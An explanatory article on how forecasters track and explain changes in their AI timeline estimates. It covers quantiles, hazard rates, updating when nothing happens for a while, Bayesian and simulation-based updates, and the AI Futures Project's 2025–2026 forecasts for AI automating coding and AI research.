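# Tracking and explaining changes in one's own timeline forecasts

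## What a timeline estimate is and how it can change

A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the date on which a defined event will happen. Engineers estimate when a bridge will open, drug companies when a medicine will be approved, and a small group of researchers when very capable AI will arrive. In conversation, people usually reduce the distribution to a single year, which causes a lot of confusion about whether someone has changed their mind.

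A revision is the difference between two dated estimates of the same event by the same forecaster. A reader who knows why the estimate changed can judge whether to change their own. Without an explanation, a change from 2031 to 2033 could reflect anything from a major discovery to a new definition of the event.

Forecasts of advanced AI are unusually useful for studying how estimates change, because several people have published dated forecasts of much the same events over a number of years. The main forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI; Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research; and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster.

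### Reading a distribution over dates

Suppose a city is digging a rail tunnel. In January 2027, a forecaster writes down the probability that the tunnel opens in each coming year, where "opens" means the first passenger train runs through it. A definition like this, which settles whether the event has happened, is called an operationalisation. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Year | Probability of opening that year | Cumulative probability by year's end | Hazard rate |
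|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% | 6.0% |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% | 12.8% |
| 2029 | 14% | 32% | 17.1% |
| 2030 | 10% | 42% | 14.7% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% | 13.8% |
| 2032 | 7% | 57% | 14.0% |
| 2033 | 6% | 63% | 14.0% |
| 2034 | 5% | 68% | 13.5% |
| 2035 | 4% | 72% | 12.5% |
| 2036 | 3% | 75% | 10.7% |
| 2037 or later | 15% | 90% | |
| Never | 10% | | |

The cumulative probability is a running total, which reaches 42% by the end of 2030. A quantile is the date at which that total reaches a given probability. The total is 18% at the end of 2028, and 2029 adds 14 points. If those points are spread evenly over the year, the total reaches 25% about halfway through 2029, which is the 25th percentile, or 25% date. The median, or 50% date, is the end of 2031. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029.

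The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. For year t it equals p(t) / (1 − F(t−1)), where p(t) is the probability that the event happens in that year and F(t−1) is the cumulative probability by the end of the previous year. For 2032 that gives 7 / (100 − 50), or 14%. The probability for 2032 is half that for 2029, but the hazard rate is almost as high. Most of the fall in the second column comes from the chance that the tunnel will already have opened by then.

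The mode here comes about two and a half years before the median, which is typical when the right tail is long. The mode is the most likely year, while the median depends on how much probability lies on either side of it. The tunnel cannot open before January 2027 but could be delayed by decades, so the probability can spread much further on the late side. If the forecaster moves 2 percentage points from each of the years 2027 to 2031 to "2037 or later", ten points in total, the median moves from the end of 2031 to the middle of 2033, but the mode stays at 2029. Reporting only the mode would hide this change in her forecast.

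The forecaster can handle the 10% on "never" in two ways. She can leave it in, as the table does, and then the cumulative probability levels off at 90%, so there is no 95% date and no average date. (If "never" held more than half of the probability, there would be no median either.) Or she can assume that the tunnel opens eventually and divide the other probabilities by 0.9, which moves the median more than seven months earlier, to the middle of May 2031. Either choice is acceptable, but she has to say which one she made. Many forecasters avoid the choice by giving the probability that the event still hasn't happened by some distant year. Kokotajlo did this at the end of 2025, when he gave 6% to there being no AGI (artificial general intelligence) even in 2050, a figure that covers both "very late" and "never".

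Real AI forecasts can be very lopsided. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, discusses one of Kokotajlo's distributions in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. It peaks in 2028, with only 27% of the probability falling by then, and its median is 2030. Its 80% interval, from the 10% date to the 90% date, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord says most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean something like three to five. He thinks "no idea when" would be a better summary, though he grants that it undersells what the distribution contains. He may be right when the goal is to tell a policymaker how to plan, but his summary is too blunt for tracking change, because "no idea" stays the same however far the forecast moves, while three quantiles would show the movement.

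Long right tails also make it misleading to subtract medians. Suppose the tunnel has two stages, digging and fitting out, and each independently takes two years with probability 60% and ten years with probability 40%. The median for each stage is two years. The total is four years with probability 36%, twelve with probability 48% and twenty with probability 16%, so its median is twelve. Subtracting the median for digging from the median for the total would therefore suggest ten years for fitting out, instead of two. Greenblatt reports the same effect in his own numbers in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His medians for two AI milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but his median time from one to the other, assuming the earlier one comes before 2035, is around 1.75 years. Part of the difference between these figures comes from that assumption,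 because he thinks progress after the first milestone is likely to be faster if that milestone comes early.

### Model outputs and all-things-considered forecasts

Some forecasters draw their distribution by judgment. Others build an explicit model with uncertain inputs and run it many times, drawing new input values for each run (a Monte Carlo simulation). The model's output is the spread of resulting dates. Forecasters can summarise it by the median of the runs, or by the single date the model gives when every input is set to its median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists these separately because they can differ significantly. In the tunnel example, setting both stages to their medians gives four years, while the median of the simulated runs is twelve.

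An all-things-considered forecast is the distribution a forecaster settles on after adjusting the model's output for what the model leaves out. When the AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland's model median for the full automation of coding was late 2030, and his all-things-considered median was mid 2032. He chose the later date mainly because he expected mistakes in the model that he could not yet identify, and because a shortage of training data might slow progress in ways the model ignores. For a later and broader milestone, he put his own date a year and a half before the model's because the model omits the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept his median the same and widened the distribution on both sides. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their colleague Brendan Halstead thought a 70% chance of coding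 automation by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

There is little evidence on whether such adjustments help. In April 2025, when an earlier model's output for a "superhuman coder" (a somewhat stronger version of coding automation) was December 2028, Lifland set his own median at 2030. In both December 2025 and August 2026, he judged that his own figure looked better. Then in November 2026 he and his colleagues came to expect that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive during 2027, which makes December 2028 look more plausible. Nobody can score either forecast until the event happens. But the two kinds of forecast can differ by a year and a half for the same person on the same day, so anyone who compares last year's model output with this year's all-things-considered forecast may see a revision that never happened.

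### The AI milestones and the time horizon

"AGI" is too loose a term to forecast well. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists fourteen common errors from an interview with Ord, including forecasting very different things under the same words. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term with narrower milestones, and three of them matter most.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This compares AI alone with humans alone, so human engineers may still be contributing when the company reaches AC. Under the model's tighter operational definition, an AC placed in the present day, with 5% of the project's computing power, would have to match the output of the project's human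 coders working without AI.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends this to research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point where a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Besides coding ability, a SAR needs what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The December 2025 definition used a slightly different standard, the project's own top researcher rather than the best in the world.

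Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project tests for this by asking whether the system could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Greenblatt worries that this test is weaker than the group intended. In his own forecasts, he also requires TED-AI to beat human experts in every reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely.

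Several of these forecasts rely on the time horizon, a measurement of existing AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the three collections of tasks that METR assembled, which range from single steps of 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR times human experts on the tasks, runs the AI on them, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A time horizon is close to meaningless without its success rate. Claude Opus 4.5, the record holder in December 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks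 lasting nearly five hours*.

The hours measure how long a task takes a human, not how long the AI works. The 50% is also slightly misleading because, as Greenblatt notes, it mostly reflects some tasks being harder for the AI than others, rather than random failure on a given task. The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he estimated a 50% horizon around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be about four times as long.

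To get from a time horizon to a date for AC, a forecaster has to extend the trend and guess how long a horizon an AC would have. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether it would have to be a hundred years. By August 2026 the group considered this weakness serious enough to add two other measures, how much AI speeds up software engineers and the revenue of the leading AI company.

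### Five reasons why two numbers can differ

A forecaster says one thing in January and another a year later. At least five things could lie behind the difference.

1. Time has passed. If the tunnel forecaster learns nothing during 2027 except that no train has run, her median in January 2028 is about June 2032, five months later than before. Stated as a distance it has shrunk, from five years to a little under four and a half.
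2. Evidence has arrived. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest single reason why they moved SAR into 2027.
3. The forecaster has reasoned differently. The AI Futures Project's rebuilt model of December 2025 put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the old one, and the group attributes more of its change of view to better modelling than to new data. Among other faults, the old model had assumed, without its builders noticing, that software research does not get harder as it goes on.
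4. The event or its conditions have been redefined. In spring 2026 Greenblatt gave 30% to AI companies being better off, by the end of 2028, without their human AI researchers than with only 2020-era AI, but about 26% to his older and stricter milestone, at which firing those people would slow work by only about 5%.
5. The answer varies from day to day. Greenblatt says that his views are not very stable on reflection, and that he had moved a moderate amount within a week after thinking a bit more.

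Redefinition is easy to miss because the headline term often stays the same. For example, in August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The project had not been clear about this before, and some of its forecasters had been assuming it all along, so the change altered the meaning of some colleagues' numbers more than others'. Definitions can also matter far more than Greenblatt's four points suggest. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Both estimates come from the same survey, so new information can't explain the 69-year gap.

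Fresh reasoning is hard to separate from day-to-day variation, and Greenblatt's week of thought could count as either. One workable test is whether the forecaster can name the consideration that moved the number. Greenblatt kept his exact percentages despite the variation because he suspects that rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly worse. This is consistent, since the last digit of a noisy estimate can still carry information.

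Most revisions have several causes. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The AI Futures Project lists as reasons the results from newly tested models, a new version of METR's test, and a revised estimate that time horizons are doubling faster. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an AC from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a change that could count as a response to evidence or as a change in judgment. Three months had also passed without an AC, which on its own would have pushed the median slightly later.

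## What happens when time passes and the event has not come

Even when a forecaster learns nothing new, a quiet year changes her forecast, and her existing distribution fixes the size of the change. Let T be the unknown date of the event, and F(t), as before, the cumulative probability by date t. Suppose date s arrives and the event has not happened. The dates up to s are now impossible. They held F(s) of the probability, so 1 − F(s) is left, and the dates between s and t hold F(t) − F(s) of that. The new cumulative probability is therefore:

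F(t | T later than s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

She sets the probability of the years that have passed to zero and scales up the probabilities of all later years and of "never" by the same factor, so their proportions to one another stay the same. Setting the right-hand side to one half gives F(t) = (1 + F(s)) / 2, so the new median is the date at which the old cumulative probability reached that value.

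If no train has run through the tunnel by January 2030, F(s) is 32% and the new median is August 2034, the date at which the old table reached 66%. Over three uneventful years, the median has moved more than two and a half years later, and the probability of "never" has risen from 10% to nearly 15%.

### Three forecasters who all say eight years

How far the median moves depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose three forecasters, Lena, Carl and Fay, each put the median date for a cure for a disease eight years away. Then four and a half years pass without a cure or any other news.

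| Forecaster | Hazard rate | Probability she or he gave to the first 4.5 years | New median, in years from the start | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | rises, then slowly falls | 25% | 10.5 | 6 |
| Carl | constant | 32% | 12.5 | 8 |
| Fay | falls | 36% | 17 | 12.5 |

Lena's distribution is lognormal, so the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. She thinks nobody can quickly finish the series of steps a cure needs, so she gives less than a 1% chance of a cure in the first year. The hazard rate climbs to about 11% a year by the seventh year as the work nears completion. It then slowly declines, because a project that late has probably hit an obstacle she did not foresee. Her 25% date was 4.5 years, and now that this time has passed without a cure, her new median is the old 62.5% date.

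Carl thinks the cure depends on a lucky laboratory observation that is equally likely in any year, and he is certain that the hazard rate is 8.3% a year. A year without a cure therefore gives him no reason to change that rate, and his median wait is still eight years.

Fay agrees with Carl about luck but doesn't know the odds. The disease may be easy to cure or very hard, and each year without a cure makes the second more likely. At the start, her probability of no cure within t years is 1 / (1 + t/8), which gives an 11% chance of a cure in the coming year. After four and a half years without a cure, her probability of one in the next year is 7%.

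Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive Fay's formula from Laplace's rule of succession. That rule estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), so its user must decide what counts as a trial. After a decade without an earthquake, the rule gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade if the decade counts as one trial, but 11/21 if it counts as ten. Making the trials ever shorter removes the ambiguity. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is then 1 / (1 + t/T). Fay is therefore forecasting as if she had already watched eight years pass without the event. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

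Many forecasters will fall between Carl and Fay. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the chance of success starts at 1 in 100 a year. After a hundred years without success, a forecaster who was very unsure of that figure should cut it to 1 in 200, while one who was much surer of it should cut it only to 1 in 110. Carl is the limiting case, a forecaster so sure of his figure that no number of failures will change it.

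A 2021 report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, shows how to update the probability of AGI as years pass without it. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much labour and computing power went into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. He also tries different definitions of a trial, meaning one chance for AGI to be developed. Counting each calendar year as one trial gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, whereas counting each 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power used on an AI system gives 15%. Under the second definition, a year without AGI still contains many trials if computing power grows quickly, so the years ahead carry more probability if that growth continues. The model leaves out how close existing systems are to AGI, which Davidson acknowledges is a weakness.

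For each year that passes without the event, the median moves later by h(now) / h(median) years, where h is the hazard rate at each date. This ratio is always 1 for Carl and 2 for Fay. For the tunnel in 2027 it is 6% divided by 14%, or about 0.43, which gives the five-month shift in the earlier example.

### Why the median drifts and the probabilities do not

The median moves later whenever a period to which the forecaster gave some probability passes without the event. If F(s) is the probability she originally gave to the event happening by time s, and it hasn't happened by then, her new median is the date by which she originally gave it a probability of (1 + F(s)) / 2, which is more than one half. She hasn't changed her mind about anything, because her original forecast already implied this later median if nothing happened in the meantime.

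Her probability that the event comes by a fixed date also falls in a quiet period, but the chance that the event arrives exactly balances this fall. In January 2027, the tunnel forecaster gives 42% to an opening by the end of 2030, including 6% to an opening during 2027. If 2027 passes quietly, her forecast drops to (42 − 6) / 94, or 38.3%. If the tunnel opens that year, it rises to 100%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted 94% and 6%, is 42% again. A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is called a martingale. A reader looking back over a run of quiet years sees only the small drops, and may wrongly conclude that the forecaster should have anticipated them.

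The mean arrival date is also a martingale if it is finite. Today's mean is the average of the means a forecaster would hold in each possible future, weighted by how likely each future is. Carl's mean is 11.5 years from the start. There is a 32% chance that the cure comes within 4.5 years, and if it does, it comes after 2.1 years on average. There is a 68% chance that it doesn't, and his mean then becomes 16 years from the start. The weighted average of 2.1 and 16 is 11.5.

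The same calculation with medians gives a different result. Carl's median is 12.5 years in the quiet futures, and in the others it is the date the cure came. The weighted average is 9.1 years, although his median today is 8, so he can expect his median to move more than a year later, even counting the futures in which the cure arrives early. The average of the later medians need not equal today's median, because a median depends only on where the halfway point falls, not on how far away the rest of the probability lies. With other distributions, the median can be expected to move earlier. If an event has a 40% chance of happening in year 1 and otherwise happens in year 10, the median today is year 10, but the average of the medians a year later is 6.4.

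Fay's forecast has no finite mean because its right tail is too heavy, and neither does any forecast that gives some probability to "never". For these forecasters, the probability of arrival by a fixed date is safer to follow and better for statistically testing their revisions.

### How people handle the problem by intuition

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave 61 American undergraduates and high-school students problems of this kind, including one in which a tourist waits at a bus stop late in the evening. There is a 60% chance that the bus still runs, and if it does, it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next six five-minute intervals. After 25 minutes without a bus, the probability that it will come at all has fallen from 60% to 20%, but the probability that it will come in the next five minutes has risen from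 10% to 20%. The two probabilities are now equal because if the bus is running, it must arrive in the last interval.

Each student answered one question about the long run and one about the next interval. One question involved the bus and the other a search through desk drawers. None gave a correct set of numbers, and only 12 got the direction of change right on both questions. In two thirds of the answers, the student held one of the two probabilities constant. One student wrote of a lost letter, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!"

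A clearer picture of the desk, showing ten drawers with two of them locked, helped a little. Of 54 new students, 18 found the right numbers, but none of the 54 then solved the bus problem. The puzzle was unfamiliar to these students, and professional forecasters may do better. Even so, intuition is poor here and the arithmetic takes only a minute, so updating a timeline by feel seems unwise.

### The complaint that AI is "always twenty years away"

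Carl's distribution shows that a forecaster can give the same distance to an event forever without contradicting himself. Lena's median also stays nearly constant for a while, at 6 to 6.5 years away between four and a half and ten years after her first forecast. Sceptics often say that AI has been twenty years away for as long as anyone has been predicting it, usually meaning that forecasters have learned nothing from their failures, but a constant distance alone doesn't show that.

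Carl's position does have a weakness. A constant median of twenty years means a hazard rate of 3.4% a year, which gives only a one in eight chance of sixty years passing without the event. A forecaster who was at all unsure of the rate should have lowered it by then, which would have made the median longer than twenty years.

Restarting the clock, by contrast, is a mistake. Suppose that after 4.5 years without the event, Lena reissues her original forecast, with a median eight years away and a 25% date 4.5 years away. Her old forecast, correctly updated, gives a 33% chance that the event happens in the next 3.5 years, but the reissued one gives 17%. She has halved the probability for the same dates without any reason. A reader needs at least two points from each of her distributions to catch this, because "eight years" alone could be Carl's coherent answer or Lena's mistake.

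The best-known evidence for the complaint comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012). *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* uses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year by which AI was 50% likely if the predictor gave one. He did not adjust dates for somewhat weaker or stronger AI, since there were about as many of one as of the other.

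Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 predictions expert and 33 non-expert. Of these, 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else, and that current predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They also found little evidence that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

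Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they took for expertise almost certainly recorded how each person had reached their prediction. The 62 "experts" were the entries based on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

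Armstrong then sorted the predictors by field and redid the count. The share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The overall share was 36%, almost the same as in the 2012 paper, but this range is 50% wider than the one used there, so the clustering looks weaker.

The comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, people's predictions were split evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, the failures would include three batches of ten-year predictions, two of twenty-year ones and one of thirty-year ones. Failed predictions therefore tend to be shorter than predictions overall, even when nobody's habits have changed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues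 that if the failures look like the whole collection, the later predictions must differ from the earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

Comparing early and late predictions directly is a better test. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the research group AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and added some missing ones, leaving 65 predictions. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and how many years away it placed the event is only 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 have similar distributions. Six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But an early survey of 63 people had a median of 50 years, though it seems to have offered no options between 20 and 50.

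So the distances did stay roughly the same, at least over the couple of decades when most of the predictions were made, which is some evidence that people were not responding to what was happening around them. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy suggests that people with no idea when a technology will come tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything under ten feels too soon without a clear path to it. That seems plausible for many of these statements. But Carl would produce the same pattern, and so would a succession of different people each making one prediction. We can't tell these explanations apart using this collection, because it mostly records single dates from different people. AI Impacts also removed repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years, which could have shown whether anyone kept predicting the same distance as time passed.

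The complaint also doesn't fit recent forecasts well. Cotra's influential report of the early 2020s centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts most of the current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Years that pass without the event can only push a median later, so something else must have moved these forecasts earlier.

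## How new evidence should move the distribution

Evidence can move a median in either direction, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. The forecaster starts from the probability she already gives to each date, her prior. For each date, she asks how probable the evidence would be if the event were going to happen then. She multiplies the two numbers, then divides each product by the total of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to one. If E is the evidence and the sum runs over every possible date s, including "never":

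P(t | E) = P(t) × P(E | t) / Σ P(s) × P(E | s)

Suppose a colleague of the tunnel forecaster divides the future into three periods. Early in 2027 the digging crew has a record month, which the colleague thinks is much more likely if the tunnel is on course to open early. The numbers are again invented.

| Tunnel opens in | Prior | Probability of a record month | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
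| 2027–2029 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 55% |
| 2030–2034 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 36% |
| 2035–2044 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 9% |

The products total 0.33, and dividing each by 0.33 gives his new distribution, the posterior. Only the ratios between the probabilities in the third column matter, so values of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would have given the same posterior. A record month is six times as probable if the tunnel opens early as if it opens late, so the likelihood ratio is six. A quiet year is a special case of the rule. It has probability zero if the event was going to happen that year and one if it was going to happen later, which leads to the formula for the passage of time.

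The same evidence can move different quantiles by very different amounts. If the colleague spreads each period's probability evenly over its years, his 25% date moves from the middle of 2029 to May 2028, just over a year. His median moves from the middle of 2032 to the end of September 2029, two years and nine months. His 75% date moves by almost four years. The 25% date was only two and a half years away, so it couldn't have moved as far as the other two.

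Bad news can have the opposite effect. Suppose the digging machine breaks, and he thinks the probability of a breakdown is 0.1 if the tunnel opens early and 0.5 in each of the other two cases. His 25% date then shifts later by more than two years, but his median shifts by only 18 months. Someone who followed only his median would underestimate how much the breakdown had changed his view of the next few years.

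### Evidence that barely moves a timeline

A forecaster can misjudge a test score and still have little reason to change her timeline. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how well AI systems would do on several benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) by the end of 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the median prediction was 88% and the best score was 81%. On a set of cybersecurity problems, the median prediction was 62% and the best score was 82%. The median predictions for research engineering and very hard mathematics were almost exactly right.

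Epoch AI's reviewer thinks that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of the software result, which could be due to chance. Bayes' rule gives a more general reason. A score of 81% should push a timeline later only if it is more probable in a world where advanced AI comes late than in one where it comes early. If those probabilities are 0.33 and 0.30, a forecaster who was evenly split should move to 52% late and 48% early.

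People with long timelines may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think that high scores show little about whether an AI can do a real job. Epoch AI's reviewer calls this view of benchmarks a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that advanced AI is decades away. Erdil would therefore learn little from a record score. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 did predict higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

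Revenue is closer to what the two camps disagree about, since customers pay for useful work. The forecasters were much further off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion.

It helps to decide in advance what evidence would change a forecast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this for a claim about Mythos, an Anthropic model. The post takes "4x" to mean that AI help is worth as much to Anthropic as having each of its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour without it. Its author thought the claim very unlikely, but committed in the title to radically shorter timelines if it proved true.

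### Checking a scenario's pace

Forecasters can also use near-term predictions to correct longer-term ones. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress up to the end of 2027 that includes many predictions people can check along the way. If real progress moves at r times the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places after m months should happen after m / r months.

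Early in 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It later raised the estimate to 75%, then gave a range of 70–90%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental work) during 2027. The table shows when that transition would start and end at each pace.

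| Pace | January 2027 becomes | December 2027 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 70% | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |

The measured pace depends heavily on how the grader averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group first averaged within categories to keep that subject from dominating. Without this step, the average in the first grading would have been 75% instead of about 65%, and the median would have been 84%. The choice of average could therefore change the result as much as several months of news.

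Dividing by r also assumes that the pace stays the same. The AI Futures Project did not expect that, because it thought growth in training compute (the computing power used to train AI) and in the number of researchers would slow. Adjusting for this with its model moved the 65% result from late 2027–mid 2029 to mid 2028–mid 2030. AI that speeds up AI research would bring the dates forward, and in November 2026 the group concluded that this speedup was happening sooner than in the scenario.

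### Filtering simulations

A forecaster with an explicit model doesn't have to guess how probable the evidence is for each date. For each simulated run, she records the date of the event and the quantities that people will be able to observe along the way. When an observation comes in, she discards the runs that don't match it. The dates in the remaining runs are her new distribution. Statisticians call this rejection sampling.

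Suppose the tunnel opens early in 300 of 1,000 simulated runs, in the middle period in 400 and late in 300. A record month occurs in 180 of the early runs, 120 of the middle ones and 30 of the late ones. She keeps only these 330 runs, and the tunnel opens early in 55% of them, the same answer as before. This method also updates every input at once. For example, if most of the runs she keeps assumed soft rock, the rock is probably soft.

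The method works less well when the observation is surprising. If only 3% of runs match, 1,000 runs leave her with 30, and a second condition may leave her with two or three. She can run the model more times, but the matching runs will still come from extreme combinations of inputs, which she probably thought about least when she built the model. Filtering also can't produce a future that the model can't generate.

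### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues applied this method to a surprising observation from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

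Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

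Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure, since 80% of a 0.9 increase in pace is about 0.7. In *AI 2027*, this speed-up comes five months later. The group had published new forecasts less than three months before. Under Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive of its model distributions, a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

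The group then kept only the simulated runs that matched the speed-up and compared the result with several simpler methods of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, given a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| The same, also given a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
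| Extending the growth in the speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid 2028 |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model that assumes progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration from automation. The filtered model gives an earlier date partly because it includes that acceleration. Its surviving runs also usually start with better AI research taste. In the median run, AI research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026.

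Adding the May speed-up makes the forecast slower because it takes into account how quickly AI improved, while the November speed-up alone shows only how far AI has come. In the model, runs that reach 1.7x in November have usually risen faster than a climb from 1.2x in May would imply. Requiring 1.2x in May removes many of the steepest runs, and the rest take longer to reach a SAR. The filtered date therefore depends heavily on how much AI was already helping half a year earlier.

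The ECI method gives two dates for a similar reason. If the staff's own estimates of their past speed-up are accurate, it gives December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, the whole speed-up must have happened since then, and the date moves to July. The method based on staff estimates gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think its assumption of steady exponential growth may be too conservative, but they also think staff may overrate how much AI helps them.

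After weighing these results, all of the forecasters thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development by much. They also gave TED-AI, the broader milestone, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's median had been about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks many of the people now revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier.

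### When a surprise should cast doubt on the model

When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 10% chance that her model had a serious fault, and that correcting the fault would have raised the probability of a 1.7x speed-up to 30%. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the speed-up gives 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for a faulty model and 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for a sound one. The chance that the model is faulty rises from 10% to about 45%, so she should give the filtered date only about half the total weight. Even if a model is sound, about one in 25 events that it gives a 4% chance will happen, but the speed of AI-assisted research is central to this model.

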